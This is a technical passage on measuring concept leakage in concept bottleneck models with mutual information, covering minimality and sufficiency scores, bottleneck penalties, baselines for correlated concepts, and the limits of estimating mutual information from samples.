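minimality = I(M_j;G_i) / I(M_j;X),  sufficiency = I(M_j;G_i) / I(G_i;X).

For shape, (S, P) has a minimality of ½ and a sufficiency of 1, and S XOR P scores 0 on both. A whole representation's minimality is the average of each variable's highest score across the factors, and its sufficiency is the average of each factor's highest score across the variables.

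In one test, they built representations of four factors by hand and varied both the dependence between the factors and the amount of mixing. Only their two scores had the properties they wanted, always giving a perfect code 1 and giving a mixed code a higher score when the factors were more dependent. In another test, they added nuisance noise to each variable, and only minimality fell. They also trained 36 encoders on each of three image collections, then imposed correlations between the factors in the evaluation data. Sufficiency still tracked how accurately a classifier could predict a factor from one variable and 1,000 examples, while the other scores became less reliable as the correlations grew. Minimality tracked Suter and colleagues' interventional robustness score, while most other scores correlated weakly or negatively with it.

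It is debatable whether a mixed code *should* score higher when the factors are more dependent. In the earlier case where shape and position determine each other, a variable that encodes position gets a perfect score for shape, so the score does not replace an intervention.

### The information bottleneck

A variable that is both sufficient and minimal solves a constrained problem, which *Variational Encoders and Autoencoders* (2021) states for general variables. With the letters used here, it is to minimise I(M;X) subject to I(M;C) = I(X;C). The **information bottleneck**, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 2000, replaces the strict constraint with a trade-off:

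minimise I(M;X) − β I(M;C).

Neither quantity is easy to compute for a neural network. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) made the objective trainable by bounding both. A predictor q(c|m) gives a lower bound on I(M;C), and the average divergence of the encoder's output from some distribution r(m) gives an upper bound on I(M;X).

Since r(m) is the same for every concept value, this penalty charges for the intended information as well as the excess. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) uses a distribution q(m|c) that depends on the target, so that the penalty applies only to I(M;X|C). In theory, the two objectives differ only in their weights, because I(M;X) = I(M;C) + I(M;X|C) and therefore

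I(M;X) − β I(M;C) = I(M;X|C) − (β − 1) I(M;C).

In practice, they differ because training uses the bounds. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that r(m) gives a looser bound on I(M;X|C) than q(m|c) does. For a variable that carries only a 1-bit shape, the bound is at least 1 bit with r(m) but can be zero with q(m|c).

Without a term that rewards the concept, the total information I(M;X) does not determine which information the variable M keeps. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves this with an input X = (C, N) made of two independent fair bits, where C is the concept. I(M;X) is 1 bit whether M copies C or N, but I(M;X|C) is 0 bits if M copies C and 1 bit if it copies N.

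Galliamov and colleagues penalise the total information in the concept layer. This also penalises information about the concepts themselves, and it can miss mixing between them. If C₁ and C₂ are independent fair bits, a layer with the variables C₁ and C₂ holds 2 bits, and so does a layer with the variables C₁ and (C₁, C₂), whose second variable mixes the two concepts. The penalty improved accuracy in several of their comparisons. For soft models with joint training, accuracy rose from 70.8% to as much as 72.7% on CUB and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, another collection of annotated photographs. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, accuracy rose in some comparisons and fell in others, never by more than 1.3 points. They also report less leakage, but the accuracy gains are not evidence of this, since leakage can also raise accuracy.

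### A penalty on each variable's excess information

Almudévar and colleagues titled their paper *There Was Never a Bottleneck* because a concept layer limits the number of variables but not the information each one holds. Reducing the concept loss pushes a variable towards being sufficient for predicting its concept, but a variable that stored the entire image could reach the same minimum as one that stored only the concept.

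Their solution is to make each variable predictable from its concept. They add a component that takes the true concept and returns a distribution q(m|c) over values of the variable. Training then minimises

L_Y + β Σ_j L_C,j + γ Σ_j KL( p(m_j|x) ‖ q(m_j|c_j) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and γ sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the divergence is an upper bound on the information that minimality forbids:

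I(M;X|C) ≤ E[ KL( p(m|x) ‖ q(m|c) ) ].

The proof takes three steps.

1. By definition, I(M;X|C) = E[log₂ (p(m|x,c) / p(m|c))]. The encoder sees only the picture, so p(m|x,c) = p(m|x).
2. Multiplying and dividing by q(m|c) inside the logarithm gives I(M;X|C) = E[log₂ (p(m|x) / q(m|c))] − E[log₂ (p(m|c) / q(m|c))].
3. The first expectation is the average divergence of q(m|c) from p(m|x). The second is the average divergence of q(m|c) from p(m|c), which is never negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger.

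The bound is exact when q(m|c) equals p(m|c), the true distribution of the variable for each concept value.

To compute the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues let the encoder produce a mean f(x) and add Gaussian noise with variance 1. They make q(m|c) a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on a target g(c). The divergence is then (f(x) − g(c))²/2 in nats, so the penalty is a squared error. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. For a continuous concept, it is 3c.

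Because these targets are fixed, the penalty can distinguish S from 1 − S, which minimality cannot do. A variable with a mean of −3 for hearts and 3 for squares contains no excess information, but its penalty is 6²/2 = 18 natural units, or 26 bits. For continuous concepts, the penalty also favours a variable that rises steadily with the concept, as alignment requires. The paper's main text and training algorithm keep the targets fixed, but an appendix describes g as a small network. If training could adjust g, the penalty would no longer determine the variable's direction.

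### What the penalty removed

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left some factors out of the concept list. On MPI3D, the label was the object's shape, and they excluded its horizontal position, which helped determine the label, and its vertical position, which did not. On Shapes3D, the label was again the shape. The floor and wall colours helped determine it, but the orientation did not. For CUB, they used 12 of the 27 attribute groups as concepts and excluded the other 15. They divided the attributes of AwA2 and CIFAR-10 similarly.

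The first three rows show the share of uncertainty about label-relevant excluded factors that the variables removed, beyond what the concepts explained. The last three rows show label accuracy.

| | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, standard model | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Excess, weak penalty | 10.7% | 2.5% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Excess, strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
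| Accuracy, standard model | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy, weak penalty | 92.7% | 100.0% | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy, strong penalty | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

For factors unrelated to the label, the excess fell to zero on MPI3D and Shapes3D even with the weak penalty. The strong penalty reduced concept accuracy by half a point on CUB and AwA2 and left it unchanged elsewhere. The standard model had neither the penalty nor encoder noise, so a comparison with it cannot separate their effects. But the noise was the same at every penalty strength, so the further fall from weak to strong on the two synthetic datasets must come from the penalty.

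The results are much weaker on photographs. The excess on CIFAR-10 fell by only a twentieth, and the change on CUB was about as large as the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the encoder may lack the capacity to remove all the excess information from varied images. Errors in predicting the concepts probably also contribute. The variables on CIFAR-10 predicted only 85% of the concepts correctly, and if the errors depend on the picture, they carry information that the true concepts don't.

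The weak-penalty result on Shapes3D also shows that the score can miss leakage. Two rival models that pass only hard concepts to the head reached 29.7% accuracy on this dataset. If that is close to the best the concepts allow, they leave at least −log₂ 0.297 ≈ 1.75 bits of uncertainty about the label. The weakly penalised model predicted every label correctly, so its variables must have supplied those bits, yet they removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours. They probably encoded the object's shape directly, which the score does not test for.

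The rival models with hard concepts limit information at a different place, where they convert their variables to hard values. On MPI3D, one of these models had an excess of 28.2% in its variables before the conversion, as much as the standard model, but its label accuracy was only 24.2%. Almudévar and colleagues object that its internal variables remain hard to interpret. This matters to someone who inspects those variables, but not to a user who reads only the hard values that the head receives.

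The penalty also makes interventions easier to define, because q(m|c) directly provides a value for each concept, whereas logit models need percentiles. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the standard model's error. With weak or medium penalties, the new models gained the most from corrections, especially when users corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where no model had much excess information, the methods hardly differed.

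### What strict minimality costs

The falls in accuracy on MPI3D and Shapes3D are intended, since the concepts there do not determine the label. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary in such cases, and Almudévar and colleagues suggest putting the missing label-relevant information in a separate variable. Choosing γ is difficult because measuring the excess this way requires annotations for the excluded factors. They propose a substitute score based on whether the learned variables are more strongly related to one another than the true concepts are. Its rank correlation with the measured excess was between 0.66 and 0.90 across the five datasets.

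Another drawback, which remains even when the concepts do determine the label, is that the penalty assumes a form for q(m|c). When the form fits, the bound can be close. For example, if the speck moves the encoder's mean by 0.5 above or below the target, the penalty is 0.18 bits and the actual excess information is 0.16 bits. But a variable with means of 2 and −2 instead of 3 and −3 has a penalty of 0.72 bits even though it has no excess information. A high penalty may therefore indicate leakage or just an unexpected scale. Almudévar and colleagues leave the choice of q(m|c) to future work.

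Strict minimality also excludes graded detail within a concept. Suppose that wings come in four equally likely shades and annotators call the darkest two "black". A variable that records the exact shade has 2 bits of information about the picture, and the annotation accounts for 1 of them. The other bit counts as excess, just as information about a speck would, though most people would say that how black the wings are is part of the concept. Listing the shade itself as the annotated factor would make this bit part of the intended information, but would require more detailed labels.

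Errors in the annotations cause a more serious problem. If annotators mislabel 10% of sprites at random, C no longer equals S. A variable that records the shape perfectly then has I(M;X|C) = H(S|C) = 0.469 bits of apparent excess, because it is right where the annotation is wrong. Strict minimality rules out such a variable, because it requires p(m|x) = p(m|c) for every picture and annotation that can occur together. If every picture can receive either annotation, all these distributions must be identical, and the variable has no information about the picture or the annotation. A moderate γ avoids this outcome, but the penalty still favors variables that record the shape less accurately.

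## Correlated concepts and the choice of a baseline

A variable can have information about a concept other than its own simply because the two concepts go together in the world. Let C₁ and C₂ be yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, that agree in 90% of pictures. Let the learned variable Ĉ₁ equal C₁ exactly. Someone who knows Ĉ₁ can guess C₂ correctly nine times in ten, so

I(Ĉ₁;C₂) = H(C₂) − H(C₂|Ĉ₁) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

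When the concepts C₁ and C₂ are correlated, a learned variable Ĉ₁ that responds only to C₁ still has information about C₂, even though nothing has leaked. A leakage measure therefore needs as its baseline the information that a perfect variable for C₁ would have about C₂.

Scores without a baseline penalise faithful representations of correlated concepts. *DisUnknown* (2021) constructs a version of Shapes3D in which the floor and wall colours share log₂(10/3) = 1.74 bits. A perfect encoder that gives each colour its own variable would have a mutual information gap of log 3 / log 10 = 0.48 for these two factors, compared with 1 if the colours were independent.

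### Independence as a training target

Training the variables to be independent does more harm than a misleading score, because independent variables cannot fully encode two concepts that share information. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*. If Ĉ₁ determined C₁ and Ĉ₂ determined C₂, the data-processing inequality would give I(Ĉ₁;Ĉ₂) ≥ I(C₁;C₂) > 0. In the 90% example, if Ĉ₂ is perfect and Ĉ₁ has to be independent of it, Ĉ₁ can carry at most 0.469 bits of information about C₁.

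They measured the effect in a linear regression that predicts two quantities from noisy observations of each. The quantities had a correlation of 0.8 in training.

| Training objective | Variance explained at correlation 0.8 | Variance explained at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Plus independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Plus conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

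The first model predicts each quantity as 0.81 times its own observation plus 0.14 times the other one. Each observation is noisy, so the other one improves the prediction as long as the correlation holds. Concept training can therefore mix correlated concepts even without a label loss. The third model has to satisfy I(Ĉ₁;Ĉ₂|C₁) = 0 and I(Ĉ₁;Ĉ₂|C₂) = 0. It uses only the matching observation for each quantity, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the correlation.

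Funke and colleagues found a similar effect in CelebA photographs they selected so that most men smiled and most women did not. An ordinary model failed on 49% of the rare non-smiling men, compared with 25% for a model with the conditional penalty.

### Three baselines

There are three ways to correct the raw figure of 0.531 bits:

- *Intervene.* Set C₂ independently of C₁, as in the definition of Λ, and measure the information that Ĉ₁ still has about C₂. Ĉ₁ does not respond to C₂, so the result is 0.
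- *Subtract* what the true concept already reveals: I(Ĉ₁;C₂) − I(C₁;C₂) = 0.531 − 0.531 = 0.
- *Condition* on the true concept: I(Ĉ₁;C₂|C₁) = H(C₂|C₁) − H(C₂|C₁,Ĉ₁) = 0.469 − 0.469 = 0.

Under all three, the faithful variable has no leakage, but their results differ for other variables. The table shows the information about C₂, in bits, in four versions of a variable named after C₁.

| Ĉ₁ | Raw | Intervene | Subtract | Condition |
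|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| (C₁, C₂) | 1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| C₁ XOR C₂ | 0 | 0 | −0.531 | 0.469 |

When Ĉ₁ copies C₂, only intervention measures the full bit. The other two baselines attribute to C₁ the part of C₂ that C₁ predicts. The XOR variable gives no information about C₂ unless C₁ is known, so only conditioning detects that information. Intervening and also conditioning on C₁ would give 1 bit.

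### The subtraction scores of Parisini and colleagues

Parisini and colleagues built two scores on subtraction. **Concepts-task leakage** (CTL) measures how much more a learned concept reveals about the label than the true concept does:

CTL_i = max( 0, [I(Ĉ_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y)] / H(Y) ).

**Interconcept leakage** (ICL) measures how much more two learned concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do:

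ICL_ij = max( 0, I(Ĉ_i;Ĉ_j) / √(H(Ĉ_i)H(Ĉ_j)) − I(C_i;C_j) / √(H(C_i)H(C_j)) ).

A model's CTL is the average over its k concepts, and its ICL is the average over all pairs of different concepts. Dividing by the entropies puts both scores between 0 and 1. Parisini and colleagues set negative differences to zero because a learned concept that carries too little information indicates poor learning, not leakage. They do this before averaging, so a poorly learned concept cannot offset leakage in another.

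In the 90% example, faithful variables have an ICL of 0.531 − 0.531 = 0. If Ĉ₁ stores both concepts and Ĉ₂ stores only C₂, the two variables share 1 bit and have entropies of 1.469 bits and 1 bit, so ICL₁₂ is 1/√1.469 − 0.531 = 0.294.

To rank two models, Parisini and colleagues conclude that A leaks more than B in either of two cases:

- both CTL and ICL are higher in A, with high statistical confidence;
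- one score is higher in A with high confidence, and the other does not differ significantly.

If CTL is higher in one model and ICL is higher in the other, the rule does not rank them. It is described as a conservative, sufficient condition, so failing to meet it does not show that the two models leak equally.

### When gains and losses cancel

Subtraction combines two quantities. Expanding I(Ĉ,C;Y) with the chain rule in both orders gives

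I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y) = I(Ĉ;Y|C) − I(C;Y|Ĉ).

The first term on the right is the information the learned variable adds to the true concept, and the second is the information it has lost. Conditioning measures only the first term, while CTL depends on the difference between the two.

Suppose C and D are independent fair bits and the label is Y = (C, D). If a variable Ĉ is meant to encode C but copies D instead, then I(Ĉ;Y) = I(C;Y) = 1 bit, so CTL is 0. But I(Ĉ;Y|C) is 1 bit, because Ĉ contains only D, which is independent of C. Concept accuracy would reveal the error, since D matches C only half the time.

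A partial loss combined with a partial gain is harder to notice. Let Ĉ take the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Rounding Ĉ gives C correctly in 97% of pictures, and checking whether it is the higher value in its pair (0.1 and 0.2, or 0.8 and 0.9) gives D correctly in 75%, with independent errors. The gain is 0.189 bits and the loss is 0.194 bits, so the difference is slightly negative and CTL is again 0. This time concept accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the 3% of errors would look like ordinary mistakes. Koh and colleagues' models were also about 97% accurate on the bird concepts.

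*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the truncation with a square, so training also penalises a concept for losing information about the label. This discourages net losses, but equal gains and losses still cancel.

ICL has a similar weakness because it compares learned variables only with each other. Suppose that, in the 90% example, Ĉ₁ copies C₂ and Ĉ₂ copies C₁. The learned variables then share 0.531 bits, just as the true concepts do, so ICL is 0. Each variable also still predicts its own concept with 90% accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga defines interconcept leakage by comparing I(Ĉ₁;C₂) with I(C₁;C₂). This would reveal the swap, because the first is 1 bit and the second is 0.531 bits.

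Conditioning can also report more than some people would call leakage. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, set out the relation between the two approaches in terms of unique and synergistic information. With the label as the target, it becomes

I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y) = Unq(Ĉ) − Unq(C),
I(Ĉ;Y|C) = Unq(Ĉ) + Syn.

Suppose the label is D alone and Ĉ = C XOR D. Neither Ĉ nor C carries any information about D by itself, so subtraction gives 0. Conditioning gives 1 bit, all of it synergistic. A head that receives Ĉ can use this bit if it can also work out C from another variable, but not from Ĉ alone.

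For Bertschinger and colleagues, Ĉ has unique information about Y if, in some decision whose rewards depend on Y, a person who sees Ĉ does better on average than one who sees C. They proposed the definition that minimises conditional information, which gives no redundancy in the four corners example. As a leakage score, unique information under this definition would be 1 bit when Ĉ copies D and Y = (C, D), and 0 for the XOR variable. It therefore avoids the cancellation without counting synergy, but it requires an optimisation and depends on one particular definition in a field where researchers disagree about which to use.

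### Information spread over several variables

CTL is computed from one learned variable at a time and ICL from two, so both can miss information that only a combination reveals. For example, each picture might contain a speck N that is black or white with equal probability, independently of everything else. One variable stores (C₁, N), the other stores (C₂, N XOR D), and the label is D. Neither variable alone predicts the label, and the speck adds nothing to the information the variables share. CTL and ICL are both 0, yet a head that receives both variables can recover D perfectly.

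Conditioning on all the concepts together detects this. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* both define leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C), where Ĉ and C now stand for the full sets of learned and true concepts. In the example it is 1 bit. The tree-based method approximates it in three steps:

1. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from true yes-or-no concepts.
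2. Within each leaf, where the examples share the same answers to the tree's questions, try to split them further by a soft concept value.
3. Count the reduction in label entropy from the split as leakage.

The joint measure, I(Y;Ĉ|C), has the opposite limitation. It detects information that enters from outside the concept list but not mixing within the list. It is 0 for swapped concepts, because a variable that stores the wrong concept adds no information once all the true concepts are known. An older measure, the Niche Impurity Score, tests for mixing by checking whether a group of learned variables can predict a concept that belongs to none of them. Parisini and colleagues found that this score was high even in hard models, which makes it a poor indicator of leakage.

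### What each baseline requires

Subtraction and conditioning use only observed data, so they depend on which combinations of concepts occur. The rows of the next table differ in how often C₁ and C₂ agree. The second column gives the raw information about C₂ in a faithful Ĉ₁ = C₁, which would be a false alarm if counted as leakage. The third column gives the conditional information about C₂ in a wrong Ĉ₁ = C₂, which is real leakage.

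| Agreement | False alarm without a baseline | Leakage that conditioning finds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 99% | 0.919 bits | 0.081 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Subtraction gives the same figures as conditioning here. As the agreement rises, the evidence comes from fewer pictures. The two concepts differ in 1,000 of 10,000 pictures at 90% agreement, and in only 100 at 99%. At 100%, a variable that copies C₁ and one that copies C₂ have the same value in every picture, so no observational measure can show which concept the variable carries.

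The **overlap assumption** is that the data contain some examples of each combination of concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) uses the concepts "red fruit" and "circular fruit", both of which apply to cherries. If cherries are the only fruit in the data, a variable named "red fruit" could respond to roundness rather than color and still make no errors.

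Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, note that a few examples in which correlated concepts differ are enough in theory to tell them apart, but in their experiments strong correlation made this harder even before it was perfect. They generated sentences with known sentiment, subject area, tense and voice, and gradually increased the correlation between pairs such as positive sentiment and science in the training data. Linear probes on two language models recovered the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. One kind of sparse autoencoder still performed well at a correlation of 1, but it needs more than ordinary observations because it learns from differences between paired inputs in which concepts change.

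Intervention works only if someone can create the combinations, but they need not occur naturally. With photographs, researchers can edit the image rather than the objects in it. Raman and colleagues mask or alter the pixels outside a concept's region and check whether the prediction changes, and they found that it does in many concept models. But this test cannot separate redness from roundness, because both depend on the same pixels, and heavily edited images may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

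Some combinations cannot exist. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of "black", which entails "dark colour". No wings are black but not dark, so an experimenter can vary "dark" independently only among wings that are not black.

Another substitute for intervention is to rebalance the test data. Funke and colleagues suggest training on correlated data but computing disentanglement scores on uncorrelated data. In the 90% example, C₁ and C₂ become independent if each picture in which they disagree gets nine times the weight of the others. Copying C₂ then shows up as a full bit. But rebalancing still needs overlap, and it does not remove correlations with unrecorded factors.

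The shuffled-label test Park used is a control for whole models rather than single variables. Each picture receives a complete set of annotations from another picture, which preserves the correlations among concepts but removes their relation to the picture and its label. Park's model learns those correlations and might have leaked through them, but it passed the test. SCBM, a related model that also captures dependence between concepts, still reached 5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with shuffled annotations, where chance is 1%. The test shows whether a design can bypass its concepts, but not what a particular variable contains after normal training.

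Even if a variable passes every observational test, changing it can have unexpected effects. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, most autoencoder features were related to only one concept, but changing the main feature for a concept often affected several concepts in the model.

### Coarse annotation

All three baselines require a decision about what the true concept is. In the earlier wing example, the wings come in four equally likely shades, and annotators call the darkest two "black". The label is whether the wings have the darkest shade, and it has 0.811 bits of entropy. The annotation gives 0.311 bits about the label, while a variable that records the exact shade gives all 0.811. The variable's CTL is therefore 0.5/0.811 = 0.62, and it gives 0.5 bits about the label conditional on the annotation. The variable looks very leaky by both measures, although it responds only to how black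 the wings are.

Intervention can give a different result, depending on how we describe the factor. If the factor is the shade, changing everything else leaves the variable unchanged, so there is no leakage. If it is the yes-or-no property, the shade is an extra detail and counts as leakage, as it does under strict minimality. We cannot use mutual information to determine which description is right.

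One argument for counting the shade as leakage is that the annotation is the only meaning anyone gave the variable. A user who reads "black wings: yes" doesn't know that the head treats two kinds of black differently, and correcting the value to 1 erases the distinction. Minimising the concept loss doesn't require the distinction either. Annotators always call the two darkest shades black, so an ideal predictor would give both a probability of 1. If their soft values differ, the difference reflects the model's confidence, which may depend on the shade but may equally depend on the lighting or the background. The scores don't distinguish these cases, since a variable that recorded the annotation and an unrelated background detail could also have a conditional score of 0.5 bits. Parisini and colleagues accordingly advise against encodings much more expressive than the annotations, such as logits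 for yes-or-no concepts.

One argument against removing the detail is that the degree of blackness is part of the ordinary concept, so a variable that rises with the shade is aligned with it. Removing it can also reduce task accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues constructed a task with three mutually exclusive concepts and a label boundary that cut across them. The true concept labels predicted the task label with 74.5% accuracy, while soft concept predictions reached 95.9%. Predicting the task label required information about where an example lay within its concept, which the annotations left out.

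Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, show that coarse annotation can also create an apparent leak about an unrelated factor. Their example is a model that recognises activities from movement data. "Walking" includes strolling and brisk walking, and some people stroll more than others. Suppose two people and two styles are equally common, and the first person strolls three times in four and the second one time in four. A variable that records walking style then carries 0.189 bits of information about the person's identity given "walking", but conditioning on the style reduces this to 0.

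Penalizing the conditional information given "walking" would therefore make the model lose information about the style, the person or both. The style is worth keeping because brisk walking resembles running. Hu and Chen group the learned representations into clusters, treat each cluster as a finer label, and refine the clusters and the representation in turn. Across seven datasets, this method beat the best rival by an average of 7.8% in accuracy when correlations shifted or the test data differed from the training data. But if the learned clusters partly encode the person, conditioning on them to measure leakage would hide a real leak.

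Their example also contains a real leak. If one person rarely walks briskly, a model may learn to classify that person's fast movements as running, and fail when the person's habits change. Both this model and one that records only walking style contain information about identity beyond the label "walking", so the coarse label is not enough to tell them apart.

Finer labels, even for a small sample of the data, can help show where the information about the label comes from. If annotators grade the shade of the wings in a few hundred photographs, researchers can condition on the grade instead of the yes-or-no answer. The information about the label that disappears when they do this was about blackness, and the rest came from another source or from differences in shade too fine for the grades to capture.

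## Estimating the information in a learned variable

In the sprite examples every probability is known, so each quantity can be calculated exactly. Someone who checks a trained model has only a finite set of pictures and the values that the variables take on them. Some of the quantities then have no finite value, and others are hard to estimate well.

### When the information is infinite

Most encoders are deterministic, so the same picture X always produces the same values. Suppose that a variable M from such an encoder varies continuously between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Dividing the range into equal bins makes M discrete. The picture determines the bin, so the bin's information about the picture equals its entropy, log₂ of the number of bins. That is 3.3 bits for 10 bins, 6.6 for 100 and 10 for 1,000. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester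 and Stratos, 2020) points out that the information between continuous variables is the highest value that any binning can reach or approach. Here the information grows without limit as bins are added, so I(X;M) is infinite. The same is true of almost any deterministic network with continuous inputs and activations, whatever it has learned.

A finite set of images gives a finite value, but it is no more useful than an infinite one. If all 11,788 images in CUB produce different values of M, then M identifies the image and carries log₂ 11,788 = 13.5 bits about it. A network with random weights would usually give the same result.

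The difficulty of estimating information led to a dispute about why neural networks perform well on new data. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby binned the activations of small networks during training. They reported that the layers first gained information about the label, then spent most of the training losing information about the input, and argued that this compression explains the networks' performance on new data. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that compression appeared with the tanh activation function, which levels off near −1 and 1, but generally not with ReLU, which keeps rising for positive inputs. They also found that networks could perform well on new data without compressing.

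A single tanh unit can show the effect. Let the input x take the eight values ±1, ±2, ±3 and ±4 with equal probability, and let M = tanh(wx). Eight bins of width 0.25 cover the range of M.

| Weight w | M for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Bins in use | Information by binning | True information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24, 0.46, 0.64, 0.76 | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 1 | 0.76, 0.96, 0.995, 0.999 | 2 | 1 bit | 3 bits |

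As the weight grows, the values crowd towards the ends of the range and the binned estimate falls by 2 bits. But M still has a different value for every input, so it has lost no information. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that in a deterministic network, the true information between the input and a layer is either constant or infinite, so it cannot fall during training. The binned estimates instead tracked how tightly the activations cluster. Clustering may well matter for learning, but the amount depends on the scale at which it is measured.

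When the listed factors are discrete, the infinite part of a noiseless variable's information is the irrelevant part, I(M_j;X|G). The minimality score of Almudévar and Ortega divides the intended information by the total, so it is zero for every such variable, whether the variable is good or bad. Adding noise, as in the method of Almudévar and colleagues, makes the total finite. With noise of standard deviation 1 and means whose average square is 9, a variable can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 9) = 1.66 bits about the picture. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the limit would be 4.9 bits, so it makes little sense to compare such figures between models with different signal-to-noise ratios.

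When the label Y is discrete, I(M;Y) cannot exceed H(Y), however finely M varies. H(Y) is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no concept and log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits for 200 bird species.

### Entropies of continuous concepts

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) of Parisini and colleagues divides the mutual information between two concepts by the square root of the product of their entropies. This works well for discrete variables because a variable's information about itself is its entropy, I(Z;Z) = H(Z), so two identical variables score 1.

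For a continuous variable, I(Z;Z) is infinite. The usual substitute for entropy is differential entropy,

h(Z) = −∫ p(z) log₂ p(z) dz,

which can be negative. It is log₂ w for a variable spread evenly over an interval of width w, so it is 0 bits for a width of 1 and −1 bit for a width of ½. Soft concepts are probabilities between 0 and 1, and no distribution on that interval has a differential entropy above zero. The product of two negative entropies is positive, so software would return a number, but the denominator would tend to grow as the model became more confident. With logits, one entropy may be positive and the other negative, and then the formula has no real value. Doubling a logit also adds 1 bit to its differential entropy without changing its information about anything else.

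Binning the soft values restores ordinary entropies but makes the score depend on the bins. For example, suppose two concepts agree in 90% of pictures, and two learned variables both follow C₂, with values above 0.5 when C₂ is present and below 0.5 when it is absent. Within each half of the range, the two values vary evenly and independently. The learned variables then share exactly 1 bit, while the true concepts share 0.531 bits. With two bins, each variable has 1 bit of entropy, and ICL is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469. With eight bins, each has 3 bits, the first term drops to ⅓, and the difference is negative, so ICL is 0. The added entropy comes from random variation unrelated to either concept, and it hides the leakage. The score for leakage about the label (CTL) avoids this problem because the only entropy in its formula is that of the discrete label.

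### The nearest-neighbour estimator

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger proposed the KSG estimator, named after their initials, in 2004. It estimates the mutual information between A and B from N examples of the pair (A, B), without using bins.

1. Choose a small number k, often 3.
2. For each example, find the distance ε to its k-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two examples is the larger of their distance in A and their distance in B.
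3. Count the other examples that are closer than ε in A alone, n_A, and those that are closer than ε in B alone, n_B.
4. Average over the examples and compute

I(A;B) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_B + 1)].

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits. If A and B are unrelated, most examples that are close in A are far apart in B, so ε must be large to include k examples, and the counts are high. With N = 1,000 and k = 3, counts of about 50 give an estimate of about 0. If A and B are strongly related, the same examples are close in both, so the counts are lower, and counts of 9 give 4.8 bits.

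If software estimated the entropy of a continuous variable Z as I(Z;Z), the formula would give a value that depends only on N and k. Distances in the pair (Z, Z) are the same as distances in Z, so both counts are always k − 1 and the estimate reduces to ψ(N) − ψ(k). This is 8.6 bits for 1,000 examples and 12.0 bits for 10,000, so an ICL with this denominator would shrink as the test set grew.

KSG relies on neighbourhoods small enough that the probability density hardly changes within them, but in many dimensions the neighbourhoods are large. A pair of soft concepts needs only two dimensions. If 1,000 examples are spread evenly over a square, a smaller square that contains three of them on average has sides 5.5% as long as the full range. A pair of concepts that are each a vector of 16 numbers needs 32 dimensions, and the sides of the equivalent cube are 83% as long as the full range. The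 estimator averages away any relation finer than the neighbourhood, so its result is usually too low.

For a discrete label, a variant of the estimator finds the distance from each example to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same label, then counts the examples of any label within that distance. Suppose a concept is present in half of 1,000 pictures, and a variable is about 0.6 when the concept is present and about 0.4 when it is absent. The estimate is then close to the correct 1 bit. If we then add fifteen coordinates of noise, each uniform between 0 and 1, the vector still determines the concept, but the estimate falls to about 0. This happens because the third-nearest neighbour with the same label is now typically more than 0.35 away, so a gap of 0.2 in one coordinate has no effect on which examples count as neighbours.

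Researchers should not subtract a score for a scalar concept from a score for a vector, because KSG can underestimate the information in the vector by more. Suppose a vector carries 0.6 bits about the label and KSG returns 0.4, while the yes-or-no annotation carries 0.5 bits and KSG returns 0.5. The estimated leakage is then −0.1 bits, but the true leakage is +0.1 bits. Comparing a model that uses vectors with one that uses single numbers has the same flaw.

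### What a sample can certify

A better estimator would not solve the problem when the amount of information is large. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N examples and is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that, for N ≥ 50, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%, no matter how much information there really is. For a data set the size of CUB, this limit is 34 bits.

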